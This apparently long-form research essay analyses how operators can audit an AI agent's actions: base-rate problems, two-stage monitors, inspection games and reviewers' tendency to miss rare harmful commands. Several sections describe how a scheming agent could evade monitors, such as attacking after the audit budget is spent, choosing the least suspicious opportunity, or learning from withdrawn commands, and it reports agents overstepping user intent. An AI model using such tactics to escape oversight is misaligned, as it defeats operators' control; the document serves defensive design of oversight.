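On the day of the attack, one action in 100,000 is harmful. The monitor has a 14% chance of flagging a harmful action, and it flags about 0.1% of all actions. The probability that a flagged action is harmful is therefore 0.00001 × 0.14 ÷ 0.001, or 0.14%. Only about one flag in 700 would be correct, even on a day when an attack is certain. If the operators audit only irreversible actions, with a catch rate of 80%, about one flag in 125 would be correct.

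People looking for something rare tend to overlook how rare it is, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), worked out its consequences for software that detects hackers. He imagined a small computer installation with 100,000 events a day, two of which were intrusions. If the detector caught both intrusions and raised 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of its alarms would be real. For about two-thirds of them to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to around 1 in 100,000 events, or one false alarm a day.

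A better catch rate would do little to change this. At that very low false alarm rate, 58% of alarms would be correct if the detector caught 70% of intrusions, and 66% if it caught all of them. Axelsson concluded that the main limit on such detectors was their ability to suppress false alarms. Several of the systems he reviewed had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. Progress since then seems to have been slow, at least for detectors that look for unusual behaviour instead of known attacks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most of these still had false alarm rates of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions at 1 in 1,000. For the server agent, a rate of 1 in 100 would mean 1,000 false alarms a day, ten times the audit budget.

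The absence of a flag is not very informative either. Before the monitor scores it, an action on the day of the attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the harmful one. If the monitor doesn't flag it, the chance falls only to about 1 in 116,000.

The audits can still be worth the money. Suppose an attack comes once in ten years and would destroy a firm worth $50 million, and each audit costs $20. Ten years of audits would cost $7.3 million. With a catch rate of 80%, they would prevent an expected loss of $40 million, even though more than 99.999% of the flags would be false. With a catch rate of 14%, they would prevent an expected loss of only $7 million, slightly less than they cost. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that when one miss can be ruinous, it is better to judge a safeguard by whether the operators can afford to check every flag, and how much of the expected damage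 those checks prevent, than by the share of false flags.

### Cheap screening followed by costly review

Combining a monitor with audits is a form of two-stage screening, which doctors have long used. Everyone gets a cheap test, and only those who test positive get a more expensive one. Suppose the first test catches a share s₁ of true cases and wrongly flags a share f₁ of everyone else, and the second has shares s₂ and f₂. If the tests' errors are independent, the two together catch s₁ × s₂ of true cases and wrongly flag f₁ × f₂ of everyone else. Since f₁ and f₂ are small, the second test removes nearly all the false alarms, but the two together also miss some extra true cases because each has to test positive twice.

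Parry, Easterbrook and Sands (2017), in *One or two serological assay testing strategy*, used this arithmetic to advise the World Health Organization on hepatitis testing. If 40 of 10,000 people have hepatitis B, and a test detects 98% of infections and wrongly flags 1% of uninfected people, their formulas give 39 detected infections and about 100 false positives. Retesting those 139 people with a second, equally good test reduces the false positives to about one but raises the expected number of missed infections from 0.8 to 1.6.

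Real screening programmes don't always start with such a good test. *The validation of a three-stage screening methodology for detecting active convulsive epilepsy* compared one, two and three stages of screening with a clinical survey that had found 35 cases among more than 4,400 people. The first stage alone found 20 of the 35 and raised 101 false alarms. Adding a second stage left 18 true cases and 6 false alarms, and a third left 17 true cases and no false alarms. The later stages lost only three true cases, but they couldn't recover the 15 that the first stage had missed. For a one-shot attack, this is a strong reason to make the first stage oversensitive and use the second to remove the false alarms.

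AI developers now use the same design. The first stage can be a probe, a small classifier that needs little compute and reads a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer). *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) treats activations as requiring no extra compute, since the model has to produce them anyway, and combines probes with methods that need more compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a version with two thresholds. The probe alone classifies the clear cases, which fall outside the thresholds, and a language model that needs more compute classifies those in between. Moving the thresholds apart sends more cases to the language model and so uses more compute.

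Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports results for a system that checks an agent's actions before they run. A model first acts as a fast filter, giving a yes-or-no answer with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model checks again, reasoning step by step before it decides. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, the filter alone let 6.6% through, and the two stages together let 17% through.

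For the server agent, a false alarm rate of 0.4% would still mean about 400 flags a day, four times what the operators can audit. But the results are considerably better than the imaginary monitor's. In the bell-curve model, a catch rate of 83% with a false alarm rate of 0.4% implies a gap of about 3.6 standard deviations. With that gap, auditing the 100 most suspicious of the 100,000 actions would catch the harmful one about 70% of the time.

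The 70% figure is unreliable. The miss rate was measured on only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The agents in those cases were also trying to help and had no reason to make their actions look innocent. Anthropic itself says the system does not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

The two stages aren't independent either, since the same model reads the same material twice. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes, the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. More reasoning about the same text may not fix that kind of error, but asking the user probably would.

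The bell curves give a rough estimate of how much it helps if monitors make independent errors. Suppose two monitors each have a gap of two standard deviations between the centres of their curves, and the operators add their scores together. The gap doubles to 4, but if the errors are independent, the spread grows only by a factor of √2, so the new gap is 4/√2, or about 2.8 standard deviations. With 100 audits among 100,000 actions, the catch rate rises from 14% to about 40%. It rises to only 22% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and stays at 14% if the two monitors always make the same errors. Running the second monitor only on actions the first flags takes less compute than running both on every action, but would catch somewhat less.

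Two-stage screening also depends on having a second test that is more accurate than the first. The National Research Council pointed out that when doctors screen for very rare conditions, they either use a test far more accurate than the polygraph or follow the first test with a more accurate one. The polygraph had no such follow-up, because no known test could settle whether an employee was a spy. Operators of AI agents are in a better position, because an auditor can find out which files a command would delete and whether another copy exists without knowing what the agent intended. Long programs and financial trades are harder to audit, because their effects may be unclear even to an expert.

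Another weakness of two-stage screening is that nobody normally checks what the first stage lets through. *A two-stage Bayesian method for estimating accuracy and disease prevalence* describes this as standard in medical screening, where people who test negative don't get the definitive test because so few of them are ill that testing them would be hard to justify. As a result, nobody can tell from the programme's own records how many cases it misses.

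The same problem affects some of the newest evidence on AI agents. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that the automatic check led to fewer harmful actions than asking users to approve each step. The programmer Simon Willison found this plausible, but noted that the check would not have prevented the action in 11% of cases. The cases came from sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged for review, so the 11% figure doesn't account for harmful actions that the pipeline missed.

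## What changes when the attacker chooses its moment?

The catch rates worked out so far are averages, which apply to lapses that happen at random. An attacker that can choose its moment looks for the one when the catch rate is lowest.

Suppose a company's audits stop 90% of harmful actions on weekdays but only 20% at weekends, when fewer people are working. The audits would stop 70% of lapses that happen on random days, but would have only a 20% chance of stopping an attacker that knows the schedule and waits for the weekend. If the company spread its effort so that the audits stopped 70% every day, they would work just as well against lapses and much better against the attacker. Inspection theory is the study of how to spread a limited number of checks when the other side is watching.

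### Dresher's inspection game

The mathematician Melvin Dresher studied a simple version of this problem. An inspector can make m inspections over n periods. An inspectee has promised to follow some rule but may break it once. In each period, the inspector decides whether to inspect, and the inspectee simultaneously decides whether to violate the rule. The inspectee can count the inspections so far. If an inspection and a violation fall in the same period, the inspector always catches the violation and the game ends.

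A successful violation gains the inspectee 1 and costs the inspector 1. A caught violation costs the inspectee a penalty b, and the inspector gains b. If the inspectee never violates, both get zero. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proved that when both sides play as well as possible, the inspector's expected payoff is

−C(n − 1, m) ÷ [the sum, for i from 0 to m, of C(n, i) × b^(m − i)]

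where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n.

Suppose there are ten days, two inspections and no penalty (b = 0). The sum reduces to its last term, C(10, 2) = 45, and C(9, 2) = 36, so the payoff is −36/45 and the violator succeeds 80% of the time. The inspector's best plan is to make all 45 pairs of days equally likely, which gives the same one-in-five chance of catching the violator as an ordinary random audit.

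The violator can't do better by watching and waiting. If the inspector comes on day one, one inspection is left for the other nine days, and a violation on day two succeeds with probability 8/9. If the inspector doesn't come, two are left, and the probability is 7/9. The inspector comes on day one 20% of the time, so the average is 0.2 × 8/9 + 0.8 × 7/9, which is 80% again.

Now let the penalty equal the reward (b = 1). The sum becomes 1 + 10 + 45 = 56, and the inspector's payoff is −36/56, or about −0.64. This is a payoff, not a probability, and two quite different plans give the violator the same 0.64:

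| Violator's plan (b = 1) | Succeeds | Caught | Never violates | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violate on day one | 82% | 18% | 0% | 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64 |
| Wait until both inspections are used up | 64% | 0% | 36% | 0.64 |

The difference between these plans matters a lot when guarding against a one-shot attack. The formula counts a catch as a gain that offsets a loss elsewhere, but the attacks a company would have caught do little to make up for losing its database. The success rate matters most to such a company, and the inspector's best schedule for b = 1 lets a day-one attack succeed slightly more often than the best schedule for b = 0.

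Von Stengel's version also covers inspectees who plan several violations, such as thefts that together yield enough nuclear material for a bomb. With no penalty, an inspectee who violates on each of the first three days can expect about 1.9 successes before the inspector ends the game. If the penalty is proportional to the reward, the best inspection schedule doesn't depend on how many violations the inspectee plans or has already got away with. This is useful because inspectors seldom know either number.

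### Random schedules and commitment

If the inspector always came on days three and seven, or followed any other fixed rule, a violator who worked out the rule would succeed every time. Choosing the dates at random reduces the success rate to 80% with the same number of inspections, even if the violator knows exactly how the inspector draws them.

An inspector can sometimes gain more by committing to the random schedule in advance. Suppose that a caught violation also hurts the inspector, though only half as much as a successful one, because it shows that the inspection regime has failed. If the inspector were sure that the inspectee would behave today, it would save its inspection for later, which would give the inspectee a reason to violate today. Without commitment, each side therefore has to be unpredictable, and the inspectee violates with some probability every day.

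An inspector who lets a random device decide when to inspect is no longer tempted to skip days that look safe. Von Stengel showed that the inspectee then violates the rule only after the inspections have run out. With ten days, two inspections and b = 1, the inspector's expected loss falls from 0.89 to 0.64, even though the chance of an inspection on any given day does not change.

This gain might be smaller for the operators of an AI agent. The result assumes that the inspector would rather see no violation than catch one. Operators might well prefer to catch one, provided they stop it in time, because it would show that their model is dangerous, whereas a deterred attacker stays in use with a clean record. If the operators gain exactly what the attacker loses, commitment adds no benefit beyond that of the random schedule itself.

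A more practical warning is that the inspectee tends to wait until the inspections run out. On busy days, the server agent's operators have more flags than they can audit. If they audit flags in the order they arrive, the audit budget runs out in the evening. An agent that can tell when this has happened, perhaps because its commands start to run without delay, can then attack without risking an audit until midnight.

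One remedy, which von Stengel suggests as an extension of the model, is to fix the rate of audits instead of the number. If the inspector inspects each day with a probability of 20%, regardless of what happened before, there are still two inspections in ten days on average, but they never run out and the violator learns nothing by counting them. With b = 4, a violation then has an expected payoff of 0.8 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, compared with 36/101, or about 0.36, under the formula for exactly two inspections. The drawback is an uneven workload, since about a third of ten-day periods would need three or more inspections.

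### What does an AI system stand to lose?

Penalties work well on people. Let p be the chance of being caught and b the penalty divided by the gain. In units of the gain, a violation then has an expected payoff of (1 − p) − pb, which is negative once p is above 1/(1 + b). A chance of being caught just above 10% is enough to deter when the penalty is nine times the gain, but the chance has to be about 99% when the penalty is a hundredth of the gain.

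It is hard to say what b would be for an AI system. Operators can retrain it, shut it down or take away its permissions, but these are penalties only if they damage something the system cares about. A system with a long-term goal might care a great deal, because retraining could remove the goal and a shutdown would end its chances of achieving it. If one copy of the model were caught, the other copies could lose their chances too, since operators would probably retrain or withdraw all of them.

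Deterrence depends on how much worse off a penalty would leave the system than if it had behaved. A model whose operators plan to replace it next month has only a month of opportunities to lose, and one that cares about nothing after the current task has nothing to lose. Deterrence also fails if the system doesn't know or doesn't believe that audits take place, or if the prize is large enough, as it might be for a system that could copy itself beyond its operators' reach. A penalty can't deter random lapses, because the system doesn't choose when they happen, though retraining after a lapse may still be useful for repairing the model.

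Overestimating the penalty can make an attack more likely to succeed. An inspector who believes that b = 10 will keep most of the inspections in reserve, expecting a violator with so much to lose to avoid acting early. The chance of an inspection on day one falls from 20% to about 8%. If the violator doesn't mind being caught, it can attack on day one and succeed 92% of the time. If the inspector chose every pair of days with equal probability, the violator would succeed 80% of the time, however much it minded being caught. Nobody has a good way to measure b for an AI system, so it seems safer for operators to plan as if it were zero.

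An audit the morning after a command has run can deter a one-shot attack but not stop it, so it gives no protection if b is zero.

### Audit games with hospital and financial records

Researchers have tested these ideas on real records, mostly from hospitals, where thousands of employees can open almost any patient's file. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, staff open records about 1.8 million times on a typical workday, and simple rules raise more than 30,000 alerts. Privacy officers can investigate only a small fraction of those alerts.

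*Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) models this as a game in which the auditor moves first. The auditor sorts alerts into types, such as an employee opening the file of a neighbour or of someone with the same surname. It then caps the number of audits for each type and works through the types in a random order. Potential snoops know this policy but not the order drawn that day. Each opens the record with the best expected payoff, or none if no record is worth the risk.

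The paper gives a small artificial example with four types of alert and enough budget for two audits. The best policy left no type completely safe to exploit. It included the most valuable type in 64% of draws and the least valuable in 38%.

The researchers compared the game's policy with simpler ones on 28 workdays of hospital access logs, which contained 48.6 million events. One simpler policy ranked alerts by how much a snoop would gain and always audited from the top. It performed very poorly because snoops could predict the audits. The game's policy deterred every potential snoop with at least 90 audits a day, just over a fifth of the average daily number of alerts. It also beat the simpler policies on a public set of 1,000 credit applications, and again deterred everyone once the audit budget was large enough.

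The deterrence depends on payoffs that the researchers made up. In the hospital test, a snoop who went after the most tempting kind of record gained 27 if not caught, lost 15 if caught, and lost 1 either way for trying. With these payoffs, snooping stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught exceeds about 62%. With no penalty for being caught, that chance would have to exceed 96%. The researchers also assumed that every employee was a perfectly rational potential snoop, and they did not test how much the results would change with other payoffs.

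*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019), a later paper from an overlapping team, allows for an attacker that adapts over time. It assumes that the attacker knows the defender's policy, which alerts the defender has already investigated, and which are waiting. The researchers trained a neural network to play each side, repeatedly looking for the best reply to the other side's strategies until neither could improve much. In one test, they used alerts from Suricata, a widely used network intrusion detector. The defender's losses were about 50% lower than if it had spread its checks evenly across alert types.

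Suricata's own priority ranking did considerably worse than the even spread, probably because some of the attacks, including one that stole data from servers' memory, triggered only lower-priority alerts. A defender who followed the ranking would never reach those alerts, because ordinary traffic in the test set off roughly 48,000 top-priority false alarms every half hour and the defender could check about 1,000 alerts.

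The second test used 284,807 credit card transactions, fewer than 0.2% of them fraudulent. The new policy typically beat the alternatives by at least 25%. One alternative, the 2018 hospital method, plans for a single period and sometimes did worse than an even spread against an attacker that could adapt between periods. But a policy that protects against a clever attacker can do worse against a crude one. When the attacker went for the most damaging fraud each time, the 2018 method beat the new policy by 8% to 13%. With a large budget, switching from this crude attacker to a rational one made the 2018 method's results nearly 18% worse, while the new policy's results barely changed.

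*To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) adds a warning. When an employee makes a suspicious request, the system may immediately warn that the access could be investigated and ask whether to proceed. The auditor commits in advance to rules that randomize both warnings and audits. The researchers tested this on 10.75 million accesses from 56 working days at the same hospital. Warnings improved the auditor's expected results by 16% with a budget of 30 audits a day and by 77% with a budget of 70, compared with the same game without warnings.

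This works because an employee in that game gains between 400 and 800 points from a successful violation but loses between 2,000 and 6,000 if caught, so a 12% to 19% chance of an audit is enough to deter. One drawback is that about 19% of ordinary users who saw a warning gave up on their request. An employee who gives up will often go back to work, but an AI agent that withdrew a command after a warning would have learned something about what the monitor flags, and might look for a better moment.

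Yan and colleagues mention that random schedules are also used for police checkpoints on the roads at Los Angeles International Airport and for assigning US air marshals to international flights. These uses resemble the AI case more closely than hospital audits do, because an attack on an airport can be one-shot, and the check has to come before it.

### Lapses and choosing attackers under the same audits

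The best plan so far for the server agent was to audit the 100 most suspicious of its 800 irreversible actions each day, with an 80% chance of catching the harmful one. This plan relies on a fixed ranking, the kind of policy that did badly in the audit games. The 80% applies to a random lapse, but an attacker that chooses its moment can avoid the actions that look most suspicious.

Suppose such an attacker has ten opportunities to do the same damage and can predict the monitor's score for each. It takes the one with the lowest score, so the monitor flags it only if all ten would have scored above the threshold. If the scores are independent and each has an 80% chance of being above the threshold, the chance of this is 0.8^10, or about 11%. With three opportunities it would be about 50%. Having more opportunities helps the attacker because it needs to use only the best one, whereas making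 repeated attempts would give the operators more chances to catch it.

The operators could set aside some of their audits for actions chosen at random, whatever their scores:

| How operators use 100 audits on 800 irreversible actions | Random lapse | Attacker picks the best of 10 opportunities | Attacker can always score below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 highest scores | 80% | 11% | 0% |
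| The 50 highest scores and 50 at random | 70% | 9% | 7% |
| 100 at random | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Random audits guarantee that no irreversible action is completely safe for the attacker, but the guarantee is weak. Moving half the audits from the highest-scoring actions to randomly chosen ones loses about 10 percentage points against a lapse and gains 7 against an attacker that can always stay below the threshold. This is worthwhile only if such an attack is at least one and a half times as likely as a lapse. Against an attacker with only ten opportunities, splitting the audits this way is slightly worse than auditing the highest scores.

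The attacker in the table is also unrealistically good at predicting scores. A real model may be unsure how the monitor works and get little feedback on its guesses. If it picked among its ten opportunities at random, the catch rate would go back to 80%. But the monitor is usually the weaker model, so the attacker may still be able to guess its scores fairly well. Operators can make this harder by keeping the scores secret and varying the monitor.

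Reducing the number of actions that need a check helps much more than rearranging the audits. If the agent took only 200 irreversible actions a day, 100 random audits would catch half of all attacks, regardless of who chose the moment. With 100 or fewer, the operators could audit every one. If audits never made mistakes, as the table assumes, the attacker would then gain nothing from choosing its moment. In practice, it could still choose an action that the auditors would misjudge.

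### Are model errors systematic or random?

How much operators should worry about an attacker that chooses its moment depends partly on how consistent AI systems' errors are. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into bias, which stays the same across attempts (as when a model keeps choosing the same wrong answer), and variance, which changes between attempts. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0, when the errors are completely consistent, to 1, when they are completely inconsistent.

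Researchers tested several models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their errors. Larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were just as random or more so, although that trend was noisy. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer on almost every attempt.

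In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a mathematical goal. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily. The researchers expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

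This is some reason to expect random lapses to be more common than chosen attacks, and to give most of the audit budget to the actions with the highest scores. It is much weaker evidence about how dangerous each is. The measure is a share of errors, so a model's errors can be very random overall and still include a few consistent ones that matter more than all the rest. Inconsistency between attempts also doesn't rule out a coherent plan within one attempt. If a model slipped into a hostile persona once in 100,000 runs, thirty attempts at a question would almost never include the slip.

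The tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers believe the training goals were well specified. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, bias could dominate as models improve, because a more capable model would pursue the wrong target more reliably. They also note that bias is hard to define for open-ended goals, which have no right answer to measure against.

An attacker that chooses its moment would hardly show up in these measurements, because the method measures mistakes and such an attacker has no reason to make any on a test. An agent that deletes records only when it knows no backup is left could answer every test question correctly, and its bias and variance would then both be zero.

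## Do reviewers notice something that almost never happens?

The catch rates calculated so far assume that an auditor who examines a harmful command always recognises it. But people become more likely to miss a target as targets become rarer, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for a tool in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

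With a 30% miss rate, the best plan's catch rate would fall from 80% to 56%. But the server agent's auditors are looking for something far rarer than one in a hundred. If an attack comes once in ten years, at most one of their 365,000 audits in that time will be of a harmful command.

Hardly any research covers targets that rare. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, comes closer than most. It analyses millions of trials from a phone game in which players look for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players seemed to respond to how often each particular item appeared, not just to how often any illegal item did. If auditors recognised 27% of harmful commands,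 the catch rate would be about 22%.

Training doesn't seem to remove the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found it in people who had just qualified to search luggage. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers slipped extra mammograms, some showing cancer, into the ordinary workload of a practice with 14 radiologists, none of whom reported noticing. The radiologists missed a larger share of the cancers in their ordinary work than in a laboratory session where cancers were common. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* suggests that rarity may explain about half of the cancers that screening misses. That is a rough guess, since a laboratory session also differs from a working day in other ways.

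*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no sign of the effect, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. An auditor would probably notice a command to erase an entire disk, however rare such commands were, but would be more likely to miss a rare command that takes some effort to recognise as harmful.

### Why do people miss rare things?

Reviewers miss rare targets partly because they stop looking too soon. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people looked at fewer objects in each image when targets were rare, and were quicker to answer that no target was there.

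People also become stricter about what counts as a target, which is like raising the monitor's suspicion threshold. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that this shift was very large, about 1.8 standard deviations (measured against how much people differ from one another). People's ability to tell targets from harmless objects changed by only 0.13 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

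The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. This can happen when striking results are easier to publish, though Caruso and colleagues think differences between the experiments are a more likely explanation. They also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

A stricter standard is quite sensible for someone who wants to make as few mistakes as possible. Suppose that harmless and harmful commands again form two bell curves, d standard deviations apart, and that a share p of the commands is harmful. The threshold that produces the fewest mistakes is then

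d/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) ÷ d

standard deviations above the centre of the harmless curve. If d is 2 and half the commands are harmful, the best threshold is 1 and the reviewer misses 16% of the harmful ones. If only 1% are harmful, the best threshold rises to 3.3 and the reviewer misses 90% of them.

This formula counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the best threshold at 1% goes back to 1. For auditors who see one harmful command in 365,000, a miss would have to be about 365,000 times as bad to bring the threshold back to 1. Losing a firm worth $50 million is 2.5 million times as bad as spending $20 on a second look at a harmless command, so these auditors should be very quick to flag a command as suspicious. But seeing almost nothing but harmless commands every day makes them slower to flag one.

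Rarity also affects where people look. People look first at things that resemble a target they expect, and they do this less when the target is rare.

In easy tasks, some misses are slips that happen because people get used to pressing the button for "nothing there". Chen and Howe (2016) note in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that letting people correct their answers can fix these slips but doesn't help in harder searches. An "are you sure?" prompt might therefore help someone reviewing an AI agent's actions who recognised the danger but clicked too fast, though it would do little for a reviewer who hadn't recognised it.

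### Planted targets

If people miss things because they are rare, an obvious remedy is to plant more of them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments on students.

In the first, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. Each did 250 ordinary searches without feedback, and 10% of these contained a T. In one version, the researchers scattered 50 extra searches among them, all containing a T, which raised the share of searches with a T to 25%. After each extra search, a red circle showed the student where the T was. The students found more of the Ts in the ordinary searches, with no increase in false alarms. They also took slightly longer to decide that no T was there. Across this version and another that grouped the extra searches in a single block, this took about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8.

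The second experiment matters most for detecting attacks. In it, 160 students looked for two targets, a T and an O. When all the planted targets were Ts, students got better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. The more often the researchers planted a letter, the more students improved at finding it.

The third experiment used an eye tracker to find out why. The researchers planted one letter four times as often as the other, and detection rose from 68% to 76% overall. Students looked first at items that resembled the frequent letter, so they were less likely to overlook it. They didn't examine more items before giving up, and once their eyes landed on a target, they were about as likely as before to fail to recognise it.

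In the fourth experiment, some students got no feedback on the planted targets, and planting still helped. Across both groups, detection of the frequently planted letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the rarely planted letter did not clearly improve. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, because students without it missed about 30% of the planted targets and were unlikely to learn from the ones they missed. Students who got feedback did better overall, but their advantage was not reliably larger in the part with planted targets, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

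The recommendation is probably consistent with the meta-analysis, in which feedback after every search made the low-prevalence effect worse. When targets are rare, feedback on every search mostly confirms that nothing was there, whereas feedback on planted targets alone reminds people that targets exist. An operator should therefore tell auditors when they have missed a planted command, but confirming every correct approval might do harm.

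When the number of audits is fixed, planted commands take the place of real ones. At the first experiment's ratio of one planted command for every five real ones, the server agent's auditors would do about 83 real audits a day instead of 100. If planting improved their recognition from 70.5% to 78.9%, the overall catch rate would rise from about 57% to 61%. But for attacks unlike the planted ones, recognition wouldn't improve and the catch rate would fall to about 54%.

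These differences are small, and an attacker that chooses its moment could also choose a kind of attack that the operators never plant. Varying the planted commands would make this harder, but each kind would then appear less often and help reviewers less. Planting many kinds of dangerous command might make people better at spotting danger in general. Becker and colleagues consider this an open question for weapons in luggage, and their letters were too simple to answer it.

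### Threat images at airports

For years, airports have planted fake threats for screeners to find. Many countries require threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that the threat was fake. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

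Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports using the system detected more threats than airports without it. Screeners also found the work more engaging. This is encouraging, but airports that adopt a new system may differ from others in staffing or training, and the performance data are classified.

Planted threats keep auditors alert and also measure how alert they are. A company that has never suffered an attack has no other direct way to know whether its auditors would recognise one. With 17 planted commands a day, it would have about 100 results in six days. If the auditors caught 70 of those 100, their true catch rate for that kind of command would probably be between 60% and 78%. Over a longer period, the company could see whether the rate falls late in a shift and schedule breaks accordingly.

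If auditors can recognise the planted commands as fakes, or if the commands are cruder than a real attack would be, the measurement will overestimate how well auditors catch real attacks. The operators also have to make sure that approving a planted command does nothing.

### A second reviewer, or planted cases?

Another common remedy is to add a second reviewer. If each of two reviewers missed 30% of harmful commands, and their errors were independent, only 9% would get past both. But some commands are harder to recognise than others, so reviewers tend to miss the same ones.

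The evidence on how much a second reviewer helps is mixed, and researchers disagree about what a 2007 experiment by Wolfe's group found. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, cite it as evidence that a second reader helps people catch rare targets. Becker and colleagues cite it as evidence against this, and Chen and Howe report that when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* also lists using two searchers among the remedies that failed in 2007. A 2021 experiment by Kunar's group did find a benefit from a second reader.

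Data from a real screening programme suggest that adding a second reader gives a useful but limited gain. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* compared the two methods using data on 28,636 women. Double reading found 148 cancers (94.8% of those present) and single reading found 137 (87.8%). These percentages imply that single reading missed about 19 cancers and that double reading recovered 11 of them. An equally good second reader who made independent errors would have recovered about 17. The difference in the share of cancers found was statistically significant, but the difference in cancers found per woman screened was not.

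A single person can also make the same mistake twice. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, participants searched the same displays more than once. In one comparison, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, when random lapses of attention would have produced 6.8%. Sending a command back to the same auditor therefore helps less than it would if misses were random.

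Chen and Howe compared planted cases with a second reader. In Victoria, Australia, two radiologists examine each mammogram, and if they disagree, a third decides. Chen and Howe proposed using one radiologist per image and using the time saved to read planted cases, which would raise the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. They tested both methods on young volunteers, using letters in one experiment and blurred discs that looked like tumours in another.

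With planted cases, the volunteers probably found more of the real targets, but they also raised more false alarms. Their ability to tell targets from other things was about the same under both methods. Chen and Howe concluded that they couldn't recommend a clinical trial. The planted cases also slowed the work. In the letter experiment, volunteers took 22.8 seconds on average to decide that an image contained no target, compared with 13.5 seconds in the two-reader method.

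This result is less discouraging for AI agents than for breast screening. A false alarm in breast screening can frighten a patient and lead to an unnecessary biopsy, while a false alarm about a command that hasn't run yet usually causes only a delay. Planted cases could therefore be worth using if they make auditors more willing to flag commands, even if the auditors become no better at telling good commands from bad ones. The volunteers also knew about the planted cases and why they were there, so operators may not need to deceive their auditors to get this benefit.

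Several simpler remedies have failed. According to Becker and colleagues, the effect persisted when people were forced to wait before answering, and when they were shown which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. Attempts to motivate people have had mixed results. In experiments by Kunar and colleagues, signing a pledge to do one's best helped people find letters but not cancers. Stressing the medical importance of the task did help them find cancers, but these volunteers had no medical training, and it may not help radiologists, who already know why the task matters. Telling volunteers, falsely, that they were missing about 40% of cancers reduced their misses but increased their false alarms, and an employer would struggle to maintain that deception among staff who can discuss what they've been told.

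One experiment did eliminate the effect by asking people which item looked most like a target, rather than whether a target was present. Becker and colleagues point out that this would be useless at an airport, because screeners would pick out an item in every bag. When another team also asked whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect returned.

The idea may suit audits of AI agents better. An auditor could pick the most dangerous command in each batch of 50, and someone could then check which files it would delete and whether another copy exists. The second step would be a factual check instead of another judgement at a glance, so it might avoid the problem, though nobody seems to have tested this.

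### From pictures to commands

In 2026, Anthropic tested its own product and found that people approving an agent's commands stopped about one in seven of the dangerous commands planted in the test.

Visual search is an imperfect model for reviewing an AI's actions. In a search task, a target such as the letter T looks the same wherever it appears, but the danger of a deletion can depend on which other copies of the data remain. If the screen doesn't show which copies remain, paying more attention won't help a reviewer much.

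The stricter standard for "yes" seems the most likely part of the effect to carry over, because it also appears outside search tasks. Caruso and colleagues describe similar shifts when people match faces, identify cancerous blood cells or watch for road hazards, but only when they get feedback. In some experiments where people sorted things into categories without feedback, they became more lenient as one category grew rarer, and included things they would earlier have left out.

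Approving commands one at a time is more like sorting than searching, so it is hard to predict whether reviewers will come to flag more commands or fewer. They rarely get explicit feedback, but nearly every time they approve a command, nothing bad happens, and this may affect them much as explicit feedback would. If they did become quicker to flag commands, they would flag more and more harmless ones, which would use up the audit budget.

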